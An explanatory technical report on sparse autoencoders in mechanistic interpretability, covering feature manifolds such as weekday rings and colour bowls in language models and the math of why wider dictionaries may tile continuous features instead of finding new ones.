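# Feature manifolds and sparse autoencoder scaling: whether larger dictionaries find new features or only tile continuous ones

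## Sparse autoencoders and features that vary continuously

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small model trained on the internal activity of a larger neural network to break that activity into parts a person can understand. SAEs are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Since 2023 researchers have scaled SAEs from hundreds of parts to millions, expecting larger ones to find more of what the network represents. Whether they do depends on what those representations look like. Some seem to be continuous shapes, such as a ring or a curved sheet, and SAEs may keep dividing such a shape into smaller pieces as they grow.

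### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector. In Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries. Image models produce a similar vector for each patch of an image.

Reading an activation vector one number at a time works badly, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which means the network represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions. A feature is something the network itself represents, such as "this text is in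 French". In the simplest picture, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the vector for a token is the sum of the directions of the features present.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more features than that, some of their directions overlap, and a reading along one of them also picks up a bit of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call this interference in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They explain that it can be tolerable when each feature is absent on most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together. In their smallest example, two features share one dimension. As both features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers them almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

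### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into $N$ numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_e(x - b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z + b$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity that sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent. Column $j$ of $W_d$ is that latent's direction, and $z_j$ is its activation, the amount of that direction that goes into the sum. The directions together make up the dictionary, and $N$ is its width. Because $N$ normally exceeds the length of $x$, often many times over, there are endless ways to rebuild the same vector, and sparsity has to pick among them. Training therefore minimises

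$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S(z)$ measures how much latent activity the SAE used, and $\lambda$ sets the price of that activity. An SAE can lower this loss in two ways: by rebuilding $x$ more accurately, or by doing it with fewer or weaker activations.

The common designs differ in $\sigma$ and $S$. The oldest uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty, which makes $S$ the sum of the activations. This penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and sets it to zero otherwise. Its $S$ usually counts the active latents (the L0). TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Because this fixes the number of active latents, training only has to minimise the reconstruction error. The sparsity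 budget is the number of latents that may be active on one input, given by $k$ or L0. With $k = 64$, one in 512 latents in a dictionary of 32,768 is active on each input.

Many papers call the latents "features". This report uses "latents" for what SAE training produces and "features" for what the network has, because researchers dispute how well the two match.

### Why researchers make dictionaries larger

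Researchers originally hoped that each latent would represent one concept. A capable language model presumably represents a very large number of concepts, so a dictionary that lists them all has to be very wide. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made this argument in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, and therefore trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

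They also found that reconstruction error falls predictably as width grows. For a fixed $k$, their fitted law has the form

$$\text{error} \approx A\,N^{-b} + e$$

in units where guessing the average vector every time scores 1. At $k = 32$ their coefficients give an exponent $b$ of about 0.16 and a floor $e$ of about 0.20, so each doubling of the width removes roughly 11% of whatever error lies above the floor. At $k = 128$ the exponent rises to about 0.22. That is slow, but steady enough to plan around. The floor came as a surprise to them, and they suggest that activation vectors may hold unstructured noise, or structure of some other kind.

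Wider dictionaries did better by other measures too. On 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, the best single latent generally predicted the answer better in a wider dictionary. But when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with the 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

Falling reconstruction error is weak evidence that SAEs learn one latent per concept, though, for a reason Gao and colleagues give in a footnote. An infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could assign a latent to every possible activation vector and reconstruct everything perfectly, but we would learn nothing from it. Real dictionaries are nowhere near that limit, but the example shows that error can fall without the dictionary capturing any new concept.

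When researchers widen a dictionary, they see feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several widths on a one-layer language model and compared how they represented base64, a scheme for writing binary data as ordinary characters. With 512 latents, one fired on base64 text. With 4,096 latents, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another on digits. This difference matters to the model's predictions because the tokenizer merges adjacent digits, so a lone digit in base64 is never followed by another digit. The researchers couldn't explain the third latent until they decoded the strings that activated it most strongly and found readable text.

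So in this case the researchers learned something new about the network from the extra latents. Bricken and colleagues went further and conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", which narrower dictionaries summarise more coarsely. The conjecture is natural if features are separate items, even a great many packed closely together, because splitting would eventually stop, but it is much less natural if a feature varies continuously. Shi and colleagues also warn that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents.

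### Features with a shape

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the activation vector in a way that leaves room for such features:

$$x = \sum_i \mathbf{S}_i\, f_i$$

Each $f_i$ is a vector of $d_i$ numbers that is zero on most inputs, and the matrix $\mathbf{S}_i$ maps it into its own subspace of the activation space. If $d_i = 1$, the feature is a single direction with a strength. If $d_i$ is larger and the values of $f_i$ trace out a continuous shape, it is a feature manifold.

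Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for whether several numbers should count as one feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts. Dog breeds, each with its own direction, are an example of parts that never occur together. A circle can't be split in either way. Knowing a point's horizontal position on the circle narrows its vertical position to two values, so the coordinates depend on each other under any rotation. No straight line passes through more than two points of the circle, so no coordinate is "off" most of the time. Because real data never fit these definitions exactly, the researchers used two scores: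 the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, and the largest share of inputs that fall in a narrow band around some line.

To find candidate multidimensional features, Engels and colleagues took existing SAEs for GPT-2 and trained their own for Mistral 7B, grouped latents with similar directions, and reconstructed the activation vectors from one group at a time. The method relies on SAEs tending to represent one such feature with many similar latents, which is a consequence of the training loss. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in calendar order. The days and months also formed rings in Mistral 7B. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on the combined scores. Few other groups were interpretable, and Engels and colleagues say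 they do not know whether their method missed more such features or whether there are not many.

Researchers have since found more examples. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) inserted different values into simple sentences, recorded the activation vector at the last token in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and examined the main directions in which these vectors varied.

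| Feature | Sentence | Inputs | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | "The hex code … is for the color" | about 900 | paraboloid (a bowl), with hue running around it |
| Temperature | "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | line |
| Age | "They are … years old." | 99 | line |
| Year | "The date is …" | 199 | helix |
| Day of the week | "It's … on …" | 420 | circle |

"Line" here means that the values are ordered from one end to the other, though their path through activation space may bend considerably.

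Two different numbers describe the size of such a feature. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the shape. The feature dimension $d_i$ is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the shape. One angle locates a point on a circle, but the circle needs a plane to contain it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1 and its $d_i$ is 2. A helix also needs one coordinate but takes up three dimensions. The bowl of colours needs two coordinates and takes up at least three dimensions. (Bhalla and colleagues, unlike Michaud and colleagues, use $d_i$ for the intrinsic dimension and $k_i$ for the dimension of the subspace.) Engels and colleagues found that the weekday ring also has an "intensity" direction along which its radius changes, and they think the whole shape is closer to a cone, which needs two coordinates and takes up three dimensions.

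### Whether the shapes affect what the model does

A shape in a plot might be a by-product that the network never uses. Researchers can test this by moving an activation vector along the shape and observing the output.

Engels and colleagues gave models calendar arithmetic prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the model's position on the ring of weekdays with the position of a different day and set everything else in the vector to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. The ring therefore carries nearly all the information about the starting day that those models need to answer. GPT-2 also has the rings but gets only 8 of the 49 weekday problems right, so having them isn't enough to do the task.

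Bhalla and colleagues ran a similar test on the Llama shapes. For temperature, they divided the range into bins and averaged the activation vectors in each bin. They then stepped from one average to the next, adding the displacement to the activations of a fixed sentence that continued "which is". The probabilities of words from "freezing" through "nice" to "burning" shifted smoothly across the steps.

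*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared steering along the curve between two points with steering along a straight line, using weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. Following the curve from Monday to Thursday moved probability through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, while following the straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. On average, outputs along the curve stayed 2.8 times closer to the model's ordinary outputs than those along the straight line. Ages have a linear order, but the curve they follow bends strongly. Distance along that curve correlated with the change in output at 0.999, compared with only 0.36 for straight-line distance.

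The best-known shape, the ring of days of the week, may not be continuous. Engels and colleagues found that the days sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases like "very late on Monday", saw the activation vector move towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the ring represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the movement in Llama-3.1-8B but considered it weak evidence of continuity. Clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

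They also repeated Wurgaft and colleagues' steering experiment at layer 2 instead of layer 28. Instead of progressing smoothly, the outputs barely changed near each day and switched quickly between days. They think steering close to the output looks smooth because so little computation remains after it. When they took activation vectors from about 33,000 excerpts of web text and subtracted the shifts that the surrounding words cause for all seven days alike, the vectors fell into seven clusters.

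This is good evidence about weekdays. If the feature amounts to seven points, a handful of latents can represent it and a wider dictionary has little left to divide. The result may not generalize, because a feature with only seven values is the most likely to be discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave colour and other truly continuous quantities for later work. Ages and years also come in whole numbers, so they might be discrete too. Colour looks like the safest example of a continuous feature in a language model. A clearer example comes from outside language. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a simulated car in a valley, where position is continuous, and the network's activation vectors formed a curve. Moving activations along the curve produced frames of the car going smoothly up the hill, while moving them in a straight line produced a blurred car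 and then a jump.

Feature manifolds exist and influence outputs, though nobody knows how common they are or how many of the known ones are continuous throughout. Their existence makes the falling error curve ambiguous. When a researcher doubles the width of a dictionary and the error drops, the new latents may represent features that the narrower dictionary missed, but they may also divide manifolds it already covered into smaller patches.

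## Why the training objective rewards extra latents on one continuous feature

Four latents are enough to rebuild every point on a circle, but the loss keeps falling as more are added. This is because the loss also penalises latent activity, and an SAE with more latents on the circle can reach the same reconstruction with less activity. Training may therefore place extra latents on the circle instead of leaving them for other features.

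### The circle experiment

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points on a circle of radius 1 in a plane, which is about the simplest feature manifold there is. The SAEs had a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and the data contained no other feature. They plotted the solutions with 4, 8 and 24 latents. With more latents, the decoder directions were closer together around the circle and each latent fired on a narrower arc. The total loss fell slightly with each increase in the number of latents and levelled off only after dozens. Michaud and colleagues doubt that the finer dictionaries are any more interpretable.

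Suppose four latents point right, up, left and down. An activation of 1 on the "right" latent alone reconstructs the rightmost point of the circle. The point at 45 degrees has a vector of the same length, but reconstructing it takes activations of 0.71 on both "right" and "up", a total of 1.41. The L1 penalty is proportional to the total activation, so it is 41% higher for the diagonal point. A fifth latent pointing at 45 degrees would remove this difference by reconstructing the point with an activation of 1.

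The paper does not work out how large the saving should be, so the following calculation is an original one. Suppose that $n$ directions are evenly spaced around the circle and that each point gets the cheapest non-negative code that rebuilds it exactly. That code uses the two directions on either side of the point. If the point lies at an angle $\psi$ from the midpoint between them, its activations add up to $\cos\psi / \cos(\pi/n)$. The average over all points is

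$$\text{average L1 cost} = \lambda\,\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

No dictionary can bring this below $\lambda$, because the activations of unit-length directions always add up to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct.

| Latents on the circle | Average cost, in units of λ | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.273 | 27% |
| 8 | 1.055 | 5.5% |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.6% |

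For large $n$ the excess is close to $\pi^2/3n^2$, so each doubling of the latents removes three quarters of it. Most of the reward is gone after the first dozen latents, which fits the slight improvements in the experiment.

Real SAEs depart from this calculation in two ways. First, they don't rebuild points exactly, because shrinking the activations a little lowers the total loss despite adding some error. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the best loss including this error is about 0.122 with four latents, and no number of latents can bring it below 0.0975. Second, they can't always compute the optimal code. As a point moves around the circle, the ideal activation of a latent rises to a sharp peak at the latent's own direction and then falls, whereas a linear map followed by a ReLU produces a rounded bump. A trained SAE with crowded latents should therefore have a somewhat higher loss than the table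 shows, but the loss still fell in the experiment.

### Spheres in more dimensions

Relatively few latents can cover a circle closely, but the same number leaves wider gaps on a sphere with more dimensions. Rebuilding a point from latents along the axes also incurs a larger sparsity penalty on such a sphere than on a circle, because a typical point has sizeable coordinates along many axes.

The rate at which the excess falls comes from an old problem in geometry. The latents' directions can be treated as the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided solid, inside the sphere. The smallest total activation that rebuilds a point on the sphere is the factor by which the polytope must grow for its surface to reach that point. For example, a square inside a circle must grow by a factor of 1.41 to reach the circle at 45 degrees from its corners. Averaged over the sphere, this factor is half the mean width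 of a second polytope, whose faces touch the sphere from outside at the latents' directions. Mean width is the average distance between two parallel planes that just enclose a solid. *Dual volume approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes* (2026) proves that the excess mean width of such an outer polytope with $n$ faces can't shrink faster than $n^{-2/D}$ in order of magnitude, where $D$ is the intrinsic dimension of the sphere, and also gives an upper bound for large $n$. For a circle, $D$ is 1, so the rate is $n^{-2}$, as in the calculation above.

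The next table combines this rate with the cost of using axes. A ReLU SAE needs two latents per axis, one for each sign, because activations can't be negative. The cost figures are also original calculations.

| Shape | Latents at two per axis | Excess cost with those latents | Share of the excess that a later doubling removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 4 | 27% | 75% |
| Ordinary sphere | 6 | 50% | 50% |
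| Sphere in seven dimensions | 14 | 119% | 21% |

In the seven-dimensional example, more than half of the activity penalty is avoidable at the start, and an SAE needs eight times as many latents to halve the avoidable part. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding tiling up to much larger dictionary sizes for high-dimensional shapes than for a circle.

Penalizing the number of active latents, rather than the sum of their activations, can also favor extra latents. Almost every point on the circle needs two of the four axes, but a single latent that points nearly at it can reconstruct it with a small error. If only the nearest latent fires, the mean squared error on a circle is about 0.05 with 8 latents and 0.006 with 24, so tiling gives a lower loss whenever the penalty per active latent exceeds that error. For higher dimensions, *Approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes* (2025)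 quotes a limit, due to Glasauer and Gruber, for the mean width of polytopes inside the ball. That width measures how well the nearest latent lines up with a typical point, and its shortfall from the ball's width also falls as $n^{-2/D}$.

### The measured loss curves

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs of many widths on hollow hyperspheres, which are spheres in several dimensions with every point at distance 1 from the centre. They used $\lambda = 0.1$ and trained each SAE for 12,000 steps on batches of 2,048 points. The loss declined gradually as the number of latents grew, and on the higher-dimensional spheres it had not plateaued by 10,000 latents. On logarithmic axes, the curves for dimensions 6 to 8 had a slope of roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents, so a hundredfold increase in latents lowered the loss by about a fifth.

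JumpReLU SAEs also showed gradual declines. Their sparsity penalty was a hyperbolic tangent of the activation, which can approximate a count of active latents. With the setting used in these runs, though, the penalty is nearly linear for activations around 1, so it acts much like an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$. The runs therefore suggest that the result doesn't depend on the plain ReLU encoder, but they provide little evidence about penalties that count latents.

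A slope of 0.05 looks far too shallow for the geometric rate, which predicts an exponent between about 0.25 and 0.4 for these spheres, depending on how one counts their dimensions. The likely reason is that the two numbers describe different quantities. Even an ideal dictionary has to activate one latent per point, and this leaves a floor of 0.0975 at $\lambda = 0.1$. If the loss on one feature is

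$$L(n) = L_\infty + G\,n^{-b}$$

with a floor $L_\infty$, then the slope on logarithmic axes is $b$ multiplied by the share of the loss that lies above the floor. Suppose that share is one sixth and $b$ is 0.3. The measured slope is then exactly 0.05. Michaud and colleagues did not subtract a floor, so their data don't settle the value of $b$, but it must be larger than 0.05.

Only the falling part of the loss affects where an SAE should put its next latent, because adding a latent to a feature lowers the loss by $L(n) - L(n+1)$, and the constant floor cancels. Anyone who reads 0.05 as the exponent of the falling part would conclude that the gains from tiling shrink more slowly than they do. The curves also depend on the spheres being hollow, and features that vary in intensity give very different curves.

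### A proof that axes are not the cheapest dictionary

The calculations so far concern evenly spaced directions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved a more general result in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. If a dictionary contains perpendicular axes, one for each dimension of a feature, adding any other direction from the same subspace strictly lowers the L1 loss, even though the axes alone can reconstruct every point.

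They considered a single feature whose values evenly cover a sphere of radius $t$, and gave every input the best possible activations, which may be negative. (A ReLU SAE represents one such signed axis with two opposite latents.) Their loss contains half the squared error, so their $\lambda$ is half of the $\lambda$ in the common convention of squared error plus $\lambda$ times activity. The proof below uses the common convention.

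The L1 penalty makes the best activation exactly $\lambda/2$ smaller than the input's coordinate on any axis where that coordinate exceeds $\lambda/2$. Raising the activation further would increase the penalty by at least as much as it reduces the error. The reconstruction therefore misses the input by $\lambda/2$ along every such axis.

These small errors add up along directions between the axes. Let the new direction have coordinates $c = (c_1, \dots, c_{d_i})$ and length 1, and take an input whose coordinates have the same signs as those of $c$. The leftover error along the new direction is

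$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(|c_1| + \dots + |c_{d_i}|\right) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|c\|_1$$

For a vector of length 1 that isn't itself an axis, $\|c\|_1$ is always greater than 1. The error along the new direction is thus above $\lambda/2$, and a small activation of the new latent saves more than it costs. For an input with other signs, the new latent can stay off and the loss is no worse than before. Averaged over all inputs, the loss falls by at least

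$$\frac{\lambda^2}{4}\left(\|c\|_1 - 1\right)^2 \Pr(\mathcal{U}_c)$$

Here $\mathcal{U}_c$ is the set of inputs whose coordinates all exceed $\lambda/2$ in absolute value and match the signs of $c$ wherever $c$ is not zero. The result holds for any positive $\lambda$ below $2t/\sqrt{d_i}$, a bound that guarantees such inputs exist.

This bound is a very loose estimate of the size of the reward. For a circle of radius 1 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a new direction at 45 degrees, it guarantees a reduction of only 0.0001, while direct calculation gives about 0.01, or 8% of the loss. The bound is loose because the proof leaves the axes' activations unchanged and only adds the new one, whereas the best code moves much of the activity from the axes to the new latent.

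Dalili and Mahdavi also considered a dictionary of fixed width that contains the axes plus spare copies of them, which neither help nor hurt. They showed that this dictionary is not a local minimum, because rotating one copy towards the diagonal by any amount lowers the loss. Training therefore need not get stuck there. A spare latent that duplicates an axis can move gradually into a tiling position, with the loss staying below its starting value all the way.

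### One latent per ray

Dalili and Mahdavi added one direction to a set of axes, while Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, examined where splitting ends if the number of latents is unlimited. The analysis covers L1 dictionary learning with non-negative activations and makes no assumption about the data distribution.

When two latents with different directions are active on the same data point, a single latent pointing from the offset $b$ toward their joint reconstruction can produce the same result with less total activation. If there are enough latents, the best dictionary therefore never has two different directions active on one point. Points on the same ray from $b$ can share a latent, which activates more strongly for points farther out, so the best dictionary has one latent for each ray of data.

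Dorrell writes the penalty as $2\lambda$, but the results here use the more common $\lambda$. A point within $\lambda/2$ of the offset $b$ adds less to the loss if no latent activates for it. A point at a larger distance $r$ gets an activation of $r - \lambda/2$ and adds $\lambda r - \lambda^2/4$ to the loss, which gives the 0.0975 floor for a circle or sphere of radius 1. When $\lambda$ is small, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

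Counting rays shows which kinds of continuous variation encourage tiling. A feature that has one direction and varies only in strength occupies a single ray from the point where it is off, or two if it takes both signs, so extra latents don't help. Dorrell confirmed this by fitting ten latents to a single varying number, and only two ever became active. In another test, a 30-latent dictionary trained on a cross-shaped set of points in a plane used four latents, one for each arm. A circle around $b$ occupies a new ray at every angle, and a straight line of values that passes to one side of $b$ occupies a new ray at every point. In principle, even a feature that looks like a straight line in activation space can therefore reward tiling.

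Dorrell also derived a test for when to stop adding latents. When an unused latent activates on a single data point whose leftover error has length $e$, a small activation $a$ reduces the squared error by about $2ea$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda a$. This lowers the total loss only if $e$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. If the solution is already a local optimum and no data point has a leftover error above $\lambda/2$, it is the best solution at any width.

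The axes of a multidimensional feature fail this test. Dalili and Mahdavi found a leftover error of $\lambda/2$ along every axis, which makes a total length of $\sqrt{d_i}$ times the threshold. For $n$ evenly spaced directions on a circle, an original calculation gives a leftover error of

$$\frac{\lambda/2}{\cos(\pi/n)}$$

on most points. That exceeds the threshold by 41% with 4 latents, by 8% with 8, and by 0.9% with 24. The test never passes for a finite number of latents on a perfectly continuous circle, so strictly speaking the reward for tiling has no end. In practice the 25th latent gains almost nothing, and the noise of training could easily hide it.

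Real dictionaries are also far from the wide limit. Training sets for SAEs often contain billions of activation vectors, while the largest dictionaries have millions of latents. A real activation vector is also a sum of many features, so one latent per ray would mean one latent for each whole combination of features, much like the infinitely wide dictionary in Gao and colleagues' footnote. The limit shows which direction the L1 objective favors, but it doesn't show how many latents a single feature would get before adding latents for combinations reduced the loss more.

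### Encoders and TopK

Both theories assume ideal activations, but a standard SAE has to compute its activations from the input in one step. Dorrell notes that the ideal and one-step activations agree in special cases, such as when the latents' directions are perpendicular. More generally, a one-step encoder can be enough when no two latents' directions form an acute angle, but a space can hold at most twice as many such directions as it has dimensions, which is the number in a set of positive and negative axes. Any dictionary that tiles more finely has neighbours at acute angles, so the theorems no longer guarantee that the loss of a trained SAE will fall. The evidence that it does fall comes from the experiments on circles and hyperspheres.

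Neither theoretical result is about TopK training, and Dalili and Mahdavi say so explicitly of theirs. TopK puts no price on activity, so activations don't shrink and leave no error for a diagonal latent to pick up. An SAE with enough active latents can rebuild a feature perfectly from its axes, and extra latents then have nothing to improve. (A budget smaller than the feature's dimension is another matter.)

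Even so, Dalili and Mahdavi found that TopK SAEs tiled simple shapes. They placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space, added 5% noise, and trained dictionaries of 256 latents with four active per input. Four latents are more than enough to represent any point on these shapes by combining the shape's axes. On the circle and the helix, latents still responded to local regions, both with TopK and with BatchTopK, a variant that applies the budget across a batch of inputs rather than to each input. ReLU SAEs did the same. A penalty on activity can't explain this in the TopK models. One possible reason is that when four latents may fire, many dictionaries reconstruct such a shape about equally well. Most of these dictionaries are not sets of axes, and the TopK objective doesn't favour the few that are.

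## How extra latents on common features could crowd out rare ones

Tiling a circle is a problem only when the latents on it could have found something new instead. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath worked out how an ideal SAE would divide a fixed number of latents among features. They adapted a model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which explains why neural networks improve steadily as they grow. The division depends on how quickly frequency falls from the most common features to the rarest, and how quickly the benefit of adding latents to a single feature shrinks.

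### Splitting the loss by feature

The model treats the SAE's loss as a sum of separate losses, one per feature. This takes three assumptions:

- Each latent serves one feature and fires only when that feature is active.
- The latent's direction lies inside that feature's subspace.
- The subspaces of different features are perpendicular to each other.

Under the first two assumptions, the reconstruction breaks into parts $\hat{x}_i$, one for each active feature, and each part lies in its own feature's subspace. The total error is then the sum of the pieces $\mathbf{S}_i f_i - \hat{x}_i$. Because the pieces are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem applies:

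$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = \sum_i \|\mathbf{S}_i f_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2$$

An L1 or L0 penalty is already a sum over latents, so it splits in the same way. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, $n_i$ the number of latents that serve it, and $L_i(n_i)$ the lowest average loss those latents can reach on inputs where the feature is active. The best dictionary of width $N$ then solves

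$$\text{minimise } \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

This is a budgeting problem. A latent is worth most where it removes the most loss, weighted by how often the feature occurs.

### When every feature is a single direction

If every feature is one direction with a strength, the first latent on a feature removes all of its loss and a second removes none. With each feature's loss scaled to fall from 1 to 0, the first latent on feature $i$ reduces the average loss by $p_i$, the feature's frequency. The best dictionary of $N$ latents therefore gives one to each of the $N$ most common features, and any added latents all go to new features.

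The model also assumes that feature frequencies follow a power law. With the features numbered from most to least common, $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the hundredth feature occurs a thousandth as often as the first. The remaining loss comes from the features beyond rank $N$, whose total frequency is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. At the same $\alpha$, a dictionary ten times as wide would therefore cut the remaining loss to about a third.

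Michaud, Liu and colleagues earlier applied the same reasoning to whole networks in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They supposed that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, which they called quanta, and that larger networks learn more of them, starting with those that are useful most often. A power law in how often quanta are useful then produces the familiar power law in the loss.

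Some SAE research uses the discrete prediction as a working assumption. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SAEs with 4,096 latents on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features, and assumes the SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most common features.

### When the loss on each feature keeps falling

Now suppose that every feature is a manifold on which extra latents keep helping. Michaud and colleagues take $L(n)$ to be proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, with the same $\beta$ for every feature. One more latent on feature $i$ then lowers the total loss by about

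$$p_i\,\beta\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$$

If this gain were larger for one feature than for another, the SAE could lower its loss by moving a latent from the second to the first. In the best dictionary the gain is therefore the same for every feature that has latents. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for $n_i$ gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

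Common features get more latents than rare ones, and $\beta$ controls how uneven the split is. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the most common feature gets about 720 times as many latents as the hundredth most common when $\beta = 0.05$, but only ten times as many when $\beta = 2$, where returns diminish quickly.

An SAE can't give a feature half a latent, so the list stops at the rank where $n_i$ falls to about 1. Call that rank $F$, for the number of features found. The allocation is then $n_i = (F/i)^\gamma$, and adding it up gives the width:

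$$N \approx F^{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{F} i^{-\gamma}$$

What happens as $N$ grows depends on whether this sum settles down.

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum approaches a fixed number, however long the list becomes. The width is then proportional to $F^\gamma$, and turning this round gives

$$F \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

Because the exponent is below 1, the number of features found grows more slowly than the number of latents. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times the latents yield about five times the features. The share of latents that correspond to a new feature here halves with every tenfold increase in latents and tends to zero, a pattern called pathological scaling.

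If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is below 1, the sum keeps growing with $F$, and the number of features found becomes proportional to $N$. Michaud and colleagues call this case benign. The constant of proportionality matters, though. It follows from the same sum:

$$\frac{F}{N} \to \frac{\beta - \alpha}{1 + \beta}$$

When $\beta$ is only slightly above $\alpha$, this share is close to zero, so a dictionary can scale benignly even though nearly all its latents are used for tiling.

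The next table solves the equation for $N$ numerically. The figures are original calculations.

| α | β | Features found with 1 million latents | Features found with 100 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 7,500 (0.75%) | 188,000 (0.19%) |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 64,000 (6.4%) | 4.2 million (4.2%) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 84,000 (8.4%) | 6.2 million (6.2%) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 260,000 (26%) | 25 million (25%) |
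| 0.5 | 2 | 500,000 (50%) | 50 million (50%) |

The first two rows are both pathological, but they would look very different to someone training SAEs. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the share falls only from 6.4% to 4.2% over a hundredfold increase in width. Brill treats the case where both exponents are small separately, because the number of features found then grows almost as fast as $N$, slower only by a logarithmic factor. The sharp boundary between the regimes applies to infinitely wide dictionaries. At the widths researchers can train, the size of the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ matters more than its sign.

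In the pathological regime, the loss from features already found shrinks as $N^{-\beta}$, while the loss from missing features shrinks faster, as $N^{-\alpha(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$ those exponents are 0.05 and 0.35, so before long almost all the remaining loss comes from manifolds that the dictionary has already found. In the benign regime, both parts shrink as $N^{-\alpha}$. Either way, the total loss follows a power law whose exponent is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so we can't tell which regime an SAE is in from a smooth error curve like the one Gao and colleagues measured. An exponent of 0.16 could mean that feature frequency falls slowly and the SAE keeps finding new features, or that tiling reduces the loss slowly and the SAE keeps tiling.

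### Where the model comes from

Brill's theory is about networks that learn to predict. Brill treats the possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid and joins two neighbouring points when the same function gives the right answer for both. If the joins are random and just dense enough, the points form clusters whose sizes follow a power law. Each cluster is a subtask, and a network must divide its $N$ degrees of freedom among the clusters. Michaud and colleagues adapted the theory to SAEs by replacing clusters with features and degrees of freedom with latents.

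In the original, $\beta = c/D$, where $D$ is the intrinsic dimension of a cluster. The loss on the cluster shrinks as $n^{-c/D}$, because covering a higher-dimensional space with small cells takes many more of them. The constant $c$ is at least 2 for a learner that predicts one constant value per cell and at least 4 for one that fits a linear function in each cell. On a grid of six or more dimensions, percolation theory (the mathematics of such random clusters) gives $\alpha = 1$ and $D = 4$. A ReLU network, with $c = 4$, then has $\beta = 1$ and is on the border between the two regimes.

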